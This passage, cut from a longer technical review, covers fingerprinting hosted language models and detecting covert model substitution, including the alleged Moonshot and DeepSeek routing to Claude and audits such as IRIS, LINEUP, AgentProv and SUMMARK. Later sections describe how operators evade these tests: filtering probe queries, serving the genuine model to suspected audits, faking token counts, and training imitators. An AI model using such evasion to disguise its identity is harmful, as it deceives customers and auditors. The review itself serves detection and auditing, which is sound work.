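| ZeroPrint | Queries | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| TRAP | Weights | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| Model Equality Testing | Queries | 0.661 | 32.9% |
| LLMmap | Queries | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| Comparing sentence embeddings | Queries | 0.581 | 28.2% |

ZeroPrint's lead over TRAP in AUC is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The more useful result is that every method that only queries the suspect model misses more than 60% of related pairs when false accusations have to be rare. More queries would help a little, since using 14 variants per prompt raised ZeroPrint's AUC to 0.778.

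These numbers are much worse than LLMPrint's, but the tests differed. ZeroPrint could use only 200 queries, while LLMPrint needs 30,000 when it gets only text. LeaFBench also includes changed system prompts and retrieval, whereas LLMPrint's main test used models with changed weights. Testing LLMPrint on LeaFBench with both limits in place would be useful.

*The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports another comparison, on 30 open models and two commercial APIs. TRAP's AUC for recognising Llama and its descendants was only 0.67, while the paper's own method, PlugAE, got 1.00. But PlugAE has an advantage because the developer plants a secret token in the model before releasing it. The token makes the model give preset answers, and it still worked fairly well after further training on code. Descendants of Llama and Llama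 2 gave 98% of the preset answers, and a descendant of Mistral gave 78%.

A developer like Moonshot could plant such a token in its next model, but not in copies of earlier models that other companies have already downloaded.

### Likeness without descent

Two models can also give similar answers without sharing weights. The best-known reason is distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers and can pick up much more than a wrong name.

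Indian media called Alpie, a model from the Indian company 169PI, India's DeepSeek. Huxiu reports that Alpie's documentation showed it to be DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. DeepSeek made that model by training a Qwen model on answers from DeepSeek R1, so its weights descend from Qwen but its style of reasoning comes from DeepSeek. A test based on writing style might well lead to DeepSeek, while token counts would probably match Qwen's.

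Optimised prompts should be less prone to this error. A student model is trained on its teacher's answers to ordinary questions, and probably never on the teacher's responses to strings of meaningless text. But this is only a reasonable guess, because the main experiments on ProFLingo and LLMPrint compared descendants with unrelated models, not students with their teachers.

The results for Mistral-7B-v0.2 suggest that even optimised prompts can mislead. Jin and colleagues say that this model wasn't fine-tuned from v0.1, yet it gave 70% of the preset wrong answers made for v0.1, more than twice as many as any of v0.1's real descendants in the test. They suspect that the two models had similar training, structure or data, and they consider the match harmless because only the original's developer could make such a similar model. That is fair in a dispute over ownership, but a tester looking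 for the exact base would identify the wrong model.

### Descent without likeness

CodeLlama reputedly started from Llama 2, but Meta then trained it on more than 500 billion further tokens, more than the roughly 300 billion used to train GPT-3 from scratch. CodeLlama gave only three of the 50 preset answers, and some unrelated models gave two, so three is too few to identify its base.

Jin and colleagues classify CodeLlama as a relative of Llama 2, not a fine-tuned version, because of how much further training it received. If they had counted it as a descendant, their test would have barely separated descendants from unrelated models. Reported accuracy can therefore depend on how much further training researchers allow before they stop counting a model as a descendant.

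### Whether queries could have exposed Composer 2

Composer 2 is probably closer to CodeLlama than to the lightly trained models on which these methods work well. Robinson's figure of three-quarters may exaggerate how far its weights moved, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute to generate practice attempts rather than to update the model. But the figure still suggests much more training than an ordinary fine-tune gets.

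Anyone could have used Kimi K2.5's public weights to build ProFLingo or LLMPrint prompts for it, though running the search on a model with over a trillion parameters would have been expensive. The prompts would also have been harder to use through Cursor, which puts a system message, tool instructions and information about recent files in front of each request. The model may also write out its reasoning before it answers, which would make it hard to measure the preferences LLMPrint uses, since they concern the first token the model writes.

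Comparing token counts would have been the easiest first test, and an optimised fingerprint might then have provided evidence for K2.5 specifically. A negative result would have been very weak evidence after so much further training. The leaked identifier immediately established the base model, which a behavioural test probably could not have done.

### When "built on" is the right description

Shao and colleagues count a model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial portion of the other model's learned parameters and, as a result, its behaviour. This excludes models that were only distilled from another model or only share its architecture. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model after long further training, because such training can change every parameter slightly without replacing what the model has learned, and "substantial" has no agreed threshold.

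The term "built on" is simpler if it refers only to where training started. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5's weights, so it is built on Kimi K2.5, however much of the compute came later. Calling it Kimi K2.5 under another name would be wrong, because Cursor's training changed what the model can do. The evidence in Huxiu's article supports saying only that Sarvam's model uses some of DeepSeek's techniques.

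Under this definition, a model can be built on another even if its operator says it did most of the training itself. Composer would no longer be built on Kimi if Cursor started again from random weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 still uses Kimi K2.5 as its base, but that Cursor is now training new models from scratch. If Cursor trained one of these on Composer 2.5's answers, the new model might still resemble Kimi in some ways without being built on it.

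## Kimi and Claude: products that send requests to more than one model

In September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly using Claude to answer some Kimi customers' requests. It made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. A product that mixes models is harder to test than one that runs a single model, because most of its answers may come from the advertised model. Published tests usually detect another model when it writes 30% of the answers, but they often miss it at 5% or 10%.

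### What Anthropic alleged

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude and displayed the replies as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests, the vast majority to Opus models. The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged about six requests a day, so few would have stood out by volume.

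Moonshot also allegedly saved some of these exchanges and used them to train its own models. Anthropic counted more than 23 million Moonshot exchanges between May and July, but that figure covers everything it attributes to Moonshot's distillation campaign, so it isn't the number of customer requests Claude answered.

DeepSeek allegedly searched incoming requests for text that identified coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, then forwarded the requests of selected users to Claude Opus. Anthropic doesn't give a number for these requests, and its figure of 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July again covers the whole distillation campaign.

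Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) mentions reports that Xiaomi did something comparable. Anthropic accused Xiaomi of replaying its users' conversations through Claude to make training data, but found no indication that those users received Claude's answers.

*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek didn't answer a question sent outside office hours. China's commerce ministry had called American distillation claims groundless before Anthropic published this one.

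The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* later reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies over user data that may have reached Anthropic. Stan (2026) also reports this in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. The investigation suggests that the regulator finds the allegation plausible, but doesn't confirm it.

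### Evidence from the supplier's own records

Anthropic's evidence comes from its records of what the fraudulent accounts sent to Claude. One Kimi user wanted an analysis of footage of a single person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. An engineer building a system for a large state-owned company revealed internal code and working credentials. Moonshot is unlikely to have invented these messages, so they are good evidence that real customers' requests reached Claude.

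They are weaker evidence that the customers then read Claude's replies. Anthropic could see what it sent back to an account, but not what appeared on a Kimi user's screen. A follow-up message responding to something only Claude had written would be convincing evidence. The published case study doesn't explain how Anthropic established that customers read the replies, and it contains no logs that outsiders could check.

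Anthropic presumably had some evidence on this point, since it distinguished Moonshot from Xiaomi on that basis. The allegation is probably true, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and nobody has published independent confirmation.

The records also can't establish the substitution rate, ρ, which is the share of requests that another model answers. Anthropic could count the requests that Moonshot forwarded but not the ones that Kimi answered. If Kimi received 3 million requests in those ten days, ρ was about 10%, and if it received 300 million, ρ was about 0.1%. 林 points out that this share partly determines how much Kimi depended on Claude.

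### What a customer could have noticed

A reply signed "Claude" would have proved little, because Kimi K2 sometimes calls itself Claude. A Claude-like style could also come from Kimi if Moonshot trained it on Claude's replies.

Token counts would have been better evidence, assuming the two models' tokenizers differ. A customer could have sent the same texts to Moonshot and to another host of the same Kimi model, then looked for requests where the difference between the two token counts suddenly changed. But Moonshot could have faked its counts.

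The customer also needs a trustworthy reference. Someone testing a relay can use the developer's official endpoint, but here the accused company runs that endpoint. The best alternative is a copy of the model's public weights running on someone else's machine, provided the product uses those weights.

DeepSeek's alleged selection rule would have defeated most audits. An auditor who sent questions straight to the API, without a coding tool, wouldn't have triggered the forwarding and would have found ρ = 0 even if most of the selected users were getting Claude. To find the substitution, the auditor would have had to send the questions through one of the listed tools, from an account DeepSeek had selected, and give the reference model the same long system prompt.

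### Routers that operators declare

A product can use several models without deceiving its users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would use a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The choice depended on factors such as the difficulty of the request and whether the user had asked the model to think hard. Smaller models took over when users reached their usage limits. GPT-5.1 kept automatic routing as a setting called Auto.

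OpenAI told its users about the routing and sent their requests only to its own models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi, but another company received their data. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified them.

Even when a product discloses that it uses a router, users may not know which model wrote a particular answer. Testing is also harder, because the product's answers come from a mixture of models and, taken together, will differ from those of any single model. The mixture depends on the questions, since hard ones go to the reasoning model more often. A tester can check one model by selecting it by name, if the product allows that.

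### Which model a fingerprint belongs to

Products can combine models in three main ways:

| Arrangement | Example | Where the fingerprint comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One model per request | An endpoint sends one request in ten to another model | Each answer has one author, but a batch of answers is a mixture |
| A switch within a conversation | Claude Sonnet writes four replies and Claude Haiku writes the rest | The author of each reply, with some of the style of the earlier replies |
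| A chain | One model drafts an answer and another rewrites, checks or summarises it | Depends on what the tester measures |

In a chain, tests of style probably identify the model that writes the final text, because that model produces the wording. The model that wrote the draft may still determine the facts in the answer or the tools that the product uses, so two tests could correctly identify different models. A checker that only approves or rejects drafts doesn't write anything, but it can still change how often each kind of answer reaches the user.

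Most of this is inference, because researchers have tested chains of models very little. Bhardwaj and Mishra describe them, but the usual formulas for mixed traffic assume that one model produced each answer. A tester who finds a clear fingerprint can say which model probably produced the measured text, but can't rule out that another model was involved.

### Why a small share is hard to find

Suppose an endpoint sends a random share ρ of requests to a substitute. Its output distribution is then

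(1 − ρ) × advertised model's distribution + ρ × substitute's distribution,

so it differs from the advertised model by only ρ times the full difference between the two models.

Suppose the advertised model answers "heads" 90% of the time and a substitute does so 50% of the time. If the endpoint sends 10% of requests to the substitute (ρ = 0.1), it answers "heads" 86% of the time. That is four percentage points below the advertised model, compared with 40 if every request went to the substitute. Random error falls with the square root of the number of answers, so detecting a gap one-tenth the size takes about 100 times as many answers.

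The same applies to maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic that Gao and colleagues used on the Llama endpoints. Mixing multiplies the distance between the distributions by ρ. Gao and colleagues used the squared distance, which is multiplied by ρ² and here falls from 0.32 to 0.0032.

But at ρ = 0.05, 100 queries have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of including at least one substituted answer. A tester who could recognise the substitute's answers individually would not need to measure a tiny shift in the average.

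*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calls an answer that is atypical of the advertised model a "tell". If the substitute gives a tell with probability q and the advertised model never does, the number of queries needed to miss the substitution with probability at most δ is about

ln(1/δ) / (ρ × q).

With ρ = 0.05, q = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, this is 150 queries. Halving ρ doubles the number instead of quadrupling it.

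Genuine models sometimes give odd answers too, which can cause false alarms. If the advertised model gave a tell only 1% of the time, 78% of 150-answer audits of an honest endpoint would include at least one. To keep false alarms below 5%, the model's tell rate must be no higher than about one in 3,000, and establishing that takes many reference answers. According to the paper, 1,000 reference answers without a single tell support an audit of at most 16 queries, and 10,000 support at most 166.

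### IRIS: estimating the share from random strings

The same paper presents IRIS, an audit designed for mixed traffic. It works as follows:

1. The tester asks the advertised model and several possible substitutes for random strings, such as eight digits or 16 zeros and ones.
2. A classifier learns to recognise each model from up to 179 statistics, including how often each digit appears and how long repeated runs are.
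3. The tester uses separate answers to set the threshold for a tell, and calculates how many queries the audit will need.
4. The suspect endpoint gets the same request that many times, and the tester counts the tells.

If f is the share of tells from the endpoint, a the share from the advertised model and q the share from the substitute, then

estimated ρ = (f − a) / (q − a).

If tells appear in 5% of the advertised model's answers, 65% of the substitute's and 23% of the endpoint's, the estimated share of requests sent to the substitute is 0.18 / 0.60, or 30%. With 80 queries, the standard error from chance alone is about eight percentage points. If the tester doesn't know the substitute, setting its rate of tells, q, to 1 gives a lower bound, here 19%.

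The main experiment used 17 models available through OpenRouter and mixed their real answers in known proportions. Each audit had 80 queries:

| True ρ | Flagged, substitute known | Average estimate | Flagged, substitute unknown | Average lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% | 6% | 14% | 4% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 32% | 7% |
| 20% | 67% | 20% | 61% | 14% |
| 30% | 85% | 30% | 78% | 20% |
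| 50% | 96% | 50% | 91% | 34% |

IRIS missed 10% substitution in most audits, although its average estimates are impressive. The columns for a known substitute cover only 218 of the 272 possible combinations of advertised model and substitute. The other 54 failed an advance check that the substitute gave enough tells. Many of those paired closely related models, such as two sizes of Qwen3, which are among the swaps a dishonest operator might find most attractive. IRIS reliably detected 30% substitution in only about half of all 272 combinations.

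The false alarm rate averaged 1.7%, but it was above 5% for nearly 8% of the combinations and reached 56% for one. In a separate check, the target was to detect 30% substitution at least 90% of the time. Only 18% of the usable combinations met it, probably because each combination had only about 33 answers for calibration.

IRIS can also estimate the shares of more than one substitute. With 200 queries and two or three substitutes, the largest error in any substitute's share was typically three or four percentage points.

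### A different model or a different setting?

Another experiment tested whether IRIS confuses a changed setting with a changed model. Here the change affected every request, and the estimates are lower bounds:

| What changed | Average estimate of ρ | Audits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0% |
| Temperature, to a nearby value | 0.04 | 8% |
| Temperature, to 1.5 or 2 | 0.11 | 30% |
| Temperature, to zero | 0.30 | 60% |
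| Reasoning effort | 0.14 | 61% |
| The base model | 0.53 | 78% |

A small change of temperature has little effect on IRIS, but the audits flagged a change in reasoning effort almost as often as a different base model. The paper argues that customers can see reasoning effort in their token counts and that the operator bills for it openly. The counts help only if they are accurate and the tester checks them.

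The true share in the last row was 1, so the estimate of 0.53 is far too low. An estimate of 0.14 could come from a change in reasoning effort, a small amount of substitution, or even a complete swap to a model that gives few tells. A tester therefore needs to match the settings before interpreting the estimate as a share of traffic.

### Estimating the share from multiple-choice answers

The low-cost relay test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* can also estimate ρ from its answers to multiple-choice questions. For every candidate substitute, it looks for the ρ that makes the relay's answers most probable, by maximising

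sum over all questions and answers of count × log((1 − ρ) × p + ρ × s),

where p and s are the probabilities that the advertised model and the substitute give that answer. The candidate with the highest result is the best guess, and its ρ is the estimated share.

One question usually isn't enough to determine both the substitute model and ρ, the share of requests it receives. Suppose the advertised model chooses "red" 90% of the time, but the relay does so in 41 of 50 answers, or 82%. This result fits a substitute that chooses "red" 10% of the time with ρ = 10%, but it fits one that chooses "red" 50% of the time with ρ = 20% equally well. The other questions can separate these explanations if the two substitutes answer them differently.

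Even if we knew the substitute was the first one, 50 answers to this question would leave a standard error of about seven percentage points. Asking five equally informative questions would reduce it to about three points. In the paper's simulations, the estimates also became more precise with more queries.

Those simulations used stored answers and a constant ρ. According to the paper, a real relay might route by prompt, service tier or load, or send the genuine model any requests that look like an audit. The estimate covers only the tester's own traffic, so it would not have helped the selected Claude Code users in the DeepSeek allegation.

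### A switch in the middle of a conversation

An operator can also save money by switching to a cheaper model partway through a long conversation. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with every message, so later replies cost much more than early ones. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied eight-turn conversations in which the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens. Using a cheaper model for those turns cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

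The cheaper model is also harder to recognise at that point, because it takes on the style of the earlier replies. Tian started with 200 real user requests and wrote the later user messages in advance with another model, so that every model received the same ones. The advertised model answered the first four turns and a substitute answered the rest. A classifier then had to recognise that the advertised model hadn't written the fifth reply:

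| Advertised model | Substitute | Detected in its own conversation | Detected after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% |

The false positive rate was between 6% and 10%. The effect was small when GPT-6.1 Sol was the advertised model, so it depends heavily on the models. Training the classifier on conversations with a switch raised detection of DeepSeek from 72% to 83%, but detection of Haiku rose only to 62%. This training didn't improve detection of MiniMax, which was missing from the training data.

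Tian then changed the earlier replies to find the cause. On average, a switch moved the classifier's score towards the advertised model by 6.5 on a log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds by several hundred. When another model paraphrased the earlier replies, this shift shrank by 2.7 or 4.3 points, depending on the paraphraser. Rewriting them in a third model's style moved the substitute's next reply towards that third model. Very little of this was copying, since only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences appeared in the earlier conversation. The effect was still strong six turns after the switch.

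Random-number questions like those in IRIS avoided this problem and detected every substitute. But they often flagged the correct model as a substitute, because a long conversation also changes a model's "random" choices. Gemma-3-27B, when asked for a random digit, answered 3 in 94% of new conversations but 7 in 77% of cases after a long conversation. When the reference answers came from new conversations, the test wrongly flagged Sonnet in 28% of long sessions and Gemma in all of them. The MMD test wrongly rejected each of the nine models in at least 55% of trials.

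### A reference with the same history

Tian's solution, LINEUP, gives the reference model the same conversation. At each audited turn, the tester sends the history and the latest message to the official endpoint several times. A scoring function rates how much each reply resembles the advertised model's writing, and the tester finds where the relay's reply ranks. Ignoring ties,

u = (reference replies with a lower score + V) / (m + 1),

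where m is the number of reference replies and V is a random number between 0 and 1. As in Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test, an honest relay's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here, small values suggest a substitute.

One turn can't provide much evidence. With four reference replies, a substitute that always ranks last still gets a u below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. LINEUP therefore adds up several turns with Fisher's method:

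statistic = −2 × (sum of ln u).

The 5% threshold for four turns is 15.5. A reply that ranks last has an average value of 0.1, and four values of 0.1 give 18.4, which triggers an alarm.

On Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol, LINEUP wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and detected 81% of sessions with a substitute. It needed 16 extra calls to the official model, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. A version that compared embeddings with MMD detected every substitute session. Both versions require the relay and the reference to use the same sampling settings and reasoning effort, so a relay's hidden system prompt could still cause a false alarm.

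### AgentProv: which tool a model picks

Products that act on a user's behalf may return mostly tool calls, which leaves little prose to analyse. *AgentProv* uses the tool calls as the fingerprint. In each test, the tester gives the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar services, and makes a neutral request to schedule a meeting. They shuffle the tools each time and keep the descriptions similar, so that position and detail don't determine the choice.

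The main experiment used 20 such tests, with 50 requests each. AgentProv sums the squared differences between the two endpoints' choice frequencies and uses a permutation test to set a threshold.

AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and raised no false alarms when it compared the models with themselves. The MMD and rank-based tests also distinguished every pair, but comparing tool choices produced fewer false alarms when the researchers added system prompts to five unchanged models. AgentProv raised a false alarm in 7% of these cases, compared with 67% for the MMD test and 53% for the rank-based test.

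The 36 models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, but AgentProv also distinguished all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models. These results apply when an operator sends every request to a substitute model. If the operator sent only 10% of requests to the substitute, the squared differences would shrink to 1% of their full size, so AgentProv would need many more requests.

The DeepSeek allegation concerns users of coding tools, so tool choices would be a natural way to investigate it. In a chain of models, though, tool choices would identify the model that plans the actions, and a different model may write the final message.

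### SUMMARK: a hidden mark in the reasoning summary

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SUMMARK, a method that watermarks this summary. The operator has to cooperate, so the method is meant for contracts, regulatory reviews and voluntary audits.

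Before the service launches, an auditor uses a secret key to choose a different set of tokens for each model. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those tokens more often. To check a summary later, the auditor counts the tokens from the advertised model's set and calculates

score = (count − usual count) / usual standard deviation,

where the usual values come from that model's own marked summaries of the same length. In an invented example, a 200-token summary normally contains 80 of the chosen tokens, with a standard deviation of seven. A summary with only 50 would score −4.3, which is strong evidence that it didn't come from the marked model.

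SUMMARK could detect substitutions between model families and between sizes in the same family, with few false alarms. The mark survived light editing better than a full rewrite by another model. The rewrite test is one of the few direct tests of a chain, in which one model's output passes through another.

A valid mark in the summary also doesn't show which model wrote the answer if a separate system writes the summary. An operator could have a cheap model answer the question and still use the marked model for the summary. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the summary. They say that proving where the answer came from would require a technical link between the answer and the summary, or evidence from the operator's servers.

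## Operators who try to hide the model

Some operators may try to fool a test to keep their base model secret, so they only have to stop testers from recognising it. Others may sell one model but serve a cheaper one, so they have to make the cheaper model pass for the advertised one. In published experiments, operators who know a test's exact questions can usually beat it, but tests with fresh questions that look like ordinary messages are much harder to beat. Trusted hardware and cryptography can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, but only if the operator cooperates.

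### A defence against LLMmap

Pasquini and colleagues tried to defeat their own tool, LLMmap, by simulating an operator who knew what kinds of question it uses. The defence checked the model's replies rather than the questions, because a tester could get past a block on exact questions by rewording them. It replaced any reply that named a model or developer, or that refused a harmful request, with either a fixed sentence or a reply from a randomly chosen model.

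Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The random replies lowered it more, probably because they pointed the classifier towards wrong models, while the fixed sentence only removed evidence.

Only three of LLMmap's eight questions directly target these two kinds of reply, though the filter may also have caught replies to other questions that happened to mention a developer. LLMmap can reach about 90% accuracy with three questions, so the remaining questions should still have been informative. Part of the drop may have come from using a classifier that was not trained on altered replies.

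Pasquini and colleagues then replaced the affected questions with other kinds, such as questions about the model's training, and accuracy returned to roughly its original level. The simulated operator didn't respond to this change, but a real one could extend the filter to the new questions, so testers may not always succeed.

But each extension makes the product worse for customers. A shopping assistant can probably avoid naming its developer without much harm, but a general chatbot that avoids every moral question is less useful. Replacing a refusal with another model's reply could even let through the harmful answer that the first model refused to give.

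Ordinary prompts are the hardest to block because they look like any customer's messages, so an operator can't filter them without refusing normal requests. LLMmap can also use random everyday tasks as prompts, but the tester has to send more of them and train a new classifier for each new set.

### Which tests survived in the 2025 substitution study

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied operators who substitute a cheaper model. It considered four ways they could hide this: changing the weights slightly, substituting the model on a random share of requests, serving the genuine model when they suspect a test, and withholding information such as log-probabilities.

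| Test | What defeated it | What it could still detect |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on answers | 8-bit copies | A different model |
| Asking the model its name | 8-bit copies, or a false name in the system prompt | A different model family, if the operator doesn't interfere |
| Model Equality Testing | 8-bit copies of small models, or an 8-bit copy of a large model on 20% of requests | An 8-bit copy of a large model on most requests |
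| Benchmark scores | 8-bit copies, hidden temperature or recognised questions | A clearly weaker model |
| Log-probabilities | Withholding them, or sending genuine ones for suspected tests | Even 8-bit copies, if the tester has the original weights |

The 8-bit copies were hard to detect from text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, and accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time.

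Benchmarks were no better at distinguishing a model from its 8-bit copy. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its copy scored 77.8%. On the science questions in GPQA, the copy scored higher, with 33.2% against 29.6%.

When a random 20% of requests went to an 8-bit copy of the advertised model, Model Equality Testing flagged the endpoint about as often as it would flag one that served only the advertised model. This was the hardest case, with a small share of requests going to a nearly identical substitute, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. In 2026, *API-TAIL* detected 10% substitution with power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, mostly with substitutes that differed more from the advertised model.

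If an operator recognises a test and sends it to the advertised model, the answers, benchmark scores and log-probabilities are all genuine. Cai and colleagues didn't measure how well this tactic works, but any test that relies on a fixed, public list of questions is vulnerable to it.

Log-probabilities were the strongest evidence when the operator provided them honestly, but four of the 11 services in the study's March 2025 comparison returned none. Small differences between GPUs and serving software also rule out an exact comparison. When Cai and colleagues set two models to always choose the most likely token, the text from commercial APIs still never exactly matched the text from a local copy across 100 prompts.

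*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports somewhat more encouraging results on changed weights. Using eight answers, it compared pairs of endpoints that served the same model at different precision. The AUC was 1.00 for Qwen3-235B, 0.85 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.67 for DeepSeek-V3.2. However, different companies ran the two endpoints in each pair, so other settings could explain some or all of the difference.

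### Imitating the advertised model

An operator can also try to make the substitute behave like the advertised model. *AgentProv*, the test based on which tools a model picks, includes several experiments on this.

The researchers told two smaller OpenAI models to act like their larger versions, and in some trials also gave them examples of the larger model's choices, but the test rejected the imitations every time. The examples made the imitation worse, nearly doubling GPT-5.4-mini's distance from GPT-5.4.

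Further training helped a small Qwen model pass as a larger model, but only on familiar questions. After learning from the larger model's choices on 48 tests, it passed on those tests (p = 1.00) but failed on 12 new ones (p = 0.013). This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that the small model had learned the answers to the tests without learning the larger model's general preferences.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* found a similar pattern for LLMPrint, which looks for a base model's preferences between pairs of words. Operators who knew the exact prompts and word pairs could escape detection completely by retraining the model. Those who knew the method but not the word pairs did much worse, and those who knew only the general idea almost always failed.

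Random substitution was more successful against *AgentProv*. GPT-4o-mini passed as GPT-4o once the genuine model answered half of the requests, and GPT-5.4-mini passed as GPT-5.4 once the genuine model answered 40%. *AgentProv* argues that needing the genuine model this often limits the benefit of cheating. I don't find that very reassuring, because an operator who uses a much cheaper model for half the requests can still cut costs by almost half. A test that reliably detects 10% substitution is a much better deterrent, because an operator can save less than a tenth of the cost without being caught.

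### Fingerprints for proving ownership

Developers may also need to recognise their own model when someone else runs it without permission. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten fingerprinting methods designed for this. In most of them, the developer trains the model to give a secret reply to a secret question. Others, including ProFLingo, use optimised prompts instead.

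The simulated operator had the model's weights and knew how each method worked, but didn't know the secret questions. It also had no other model of equal quality, since an operator that had one would have little reason to take somebody else's.

The attacks defeated every fingerprint check for eight of the methods, 94% of checks for another and 65% for the last. The model's scores on ordinary benchmarks usually fell by less than 10%. Secret replies were vulnerable because the model was unusually confident in them and the developer checked for nearly exact wording. ProFLingo was vulnerable because its prompts contain meaningless text, which an operator can recognise and refuse without affecting customers.

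LLMPrint also uses optimised text, so it may have the same problem. Its tests covered operators who retrained the model, but not operators who refused odd-looking prompts.

Despite the 65% result, a developer could still identify the model by combining many answers. This method adds a watermark to the model's answers on one subject. After the attack, about 35% of answers still had a p-value below 0.01, compared with an expected 1% from an unrelated model. In 100 independent answers, that would be about 35 positive results instead of one, which is overwhelming evidence. Nasery and colleagues agree that asking more questions would help, but warn that the operator might then work out the subject and block it.

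The paper that introduced the watermark, now titled *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), reports that the watermark survived every adversary tested, including ones who paraphrased the output. This is compatible with the result from Nasery and colleagues, because they used a different attack, which estimated the hidden pattern and suppressed it.

Their experiments covered chat models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, not reasoning models or models that use tools. They also left out the rank-based test from Zhu and colleagues, which uses ordinary messages and doesn't share these weaknesses. They advise designers to use questions that look natural and not to rely on the model repeating a memorised reply.

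### False token counts

An operator can also leave the answers unchanged and falsify the information that comes with them. In a control experiment from August 2026, Xi set up an endpoint that was advertised as GLM-5.3 but sent requests to Kimi K2. The endpoint reported the token counts that GLM-5.3 would have given.

The false counts passed the token-count test because they matched the real GLM-5.3's on every text. The true counts would have failed, since their difference from GLM-5.3's varied from −9 to −3. But when Xi asked the model who it was, it said it was Kimi, from Moonshot AI. Xi's protocol treats such a conflict between token counts and behaviour as an alarm.

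The alarm worked here, but it relied on the model giving its real name. Models sometimes get their own names wrong, and an operator can easily falsify the answer. A tester would do better to compare the token counts with the results of a stronger behavioural test, such as KBF's questions about obscure facts. The operator would then have to falsify both kinds of evidence so that they matched.

Xi also considers false catalogue entries. A tester can check some of these directly, for example by sending a very long message or an image. These checks cannot detect a quantized copy, which has the same tokenizer and can have the same limits as the original.

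### Whether the tester or the operator has the advantage

Pasquini and colleagues argue that hiding a model completely is probably impractical. Every answer carries some information about the model that wrote it, so an operator can't remove that information without changing the answers customers pay for.

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, argue that an operator who knows the test can pass it with a weaker model. They lightly trained weaker models to imitate stronger ones, and report that these consistently passed several common tests at low cost while remaining useful. They agree that a small model can't imitate a much larger one on everything, but it only has to do so on the questions the tester asks, and only closely enough for the tester's classifier to misidentify it.

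Their mathematical argument is that if the test questions vary in only a few ways, a small correction to the weaker model's weights can remove most of the difference on those questions. The proof covers a single table of weights rather than a whole language model, so it explains why the attack can work but not how well it will work on a particular product.

The two arguments make different assumptions:

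| | Hiding is costly | A prepared operator can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of questions | The operator can't distinguish them from customers' messages | The operator knows the method and the kind of question, and sometimes the exact questions |
| Number of samples | The tester can keep asking | The tester can afford only a limited number |
| Operator's budget | Too small to serve the genuine model widely or make the product worse | Enough for light training, or for genuine answers to suspected tests |

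The evidence is mixed on whether new questions of a familiar kind are enough to catch an operator who is hiding the model. The imitator in *AgentProv* failed on them, but Zhang, Li and Wang's models passed even though the operator was assumed not to know the exact questions. They also found that an operator can keep adapting as the tests change. A tester facing a determined operator should therefore change the kind of question as well as the wording.

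A full *AgentProv* audit costs less than $1, so cost doesn't seem to be a big obstacle for the tester. *AgentProv* suggests keeping some questions private and replacing them regularly. Keeping them secret is harder than covering the cost, because the operator sees every question the tester sends and can recognise it next time.

I think customers do best to test with requests from their own work and compare the answers with a trusted reference. If the operator substitutes another model on those requests, the test may detect it. If the operator suspects a test and serves the genuine model, the customer has at least received the right model for real work. A public auditor lacks this advantage because an operator can serve the genuine model only to the auditor.

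### Attestation by trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement containing a hash of the software and weights running inside. A customer checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's key and compares the hash with the one published for the advertised model. Because the hash changes if the software or weights change, this could detect an 8-bit copy even if its answers were indistinguishable from the original's.

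Cai and colleagues measured the cost in 2025 by running Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 GPU:

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
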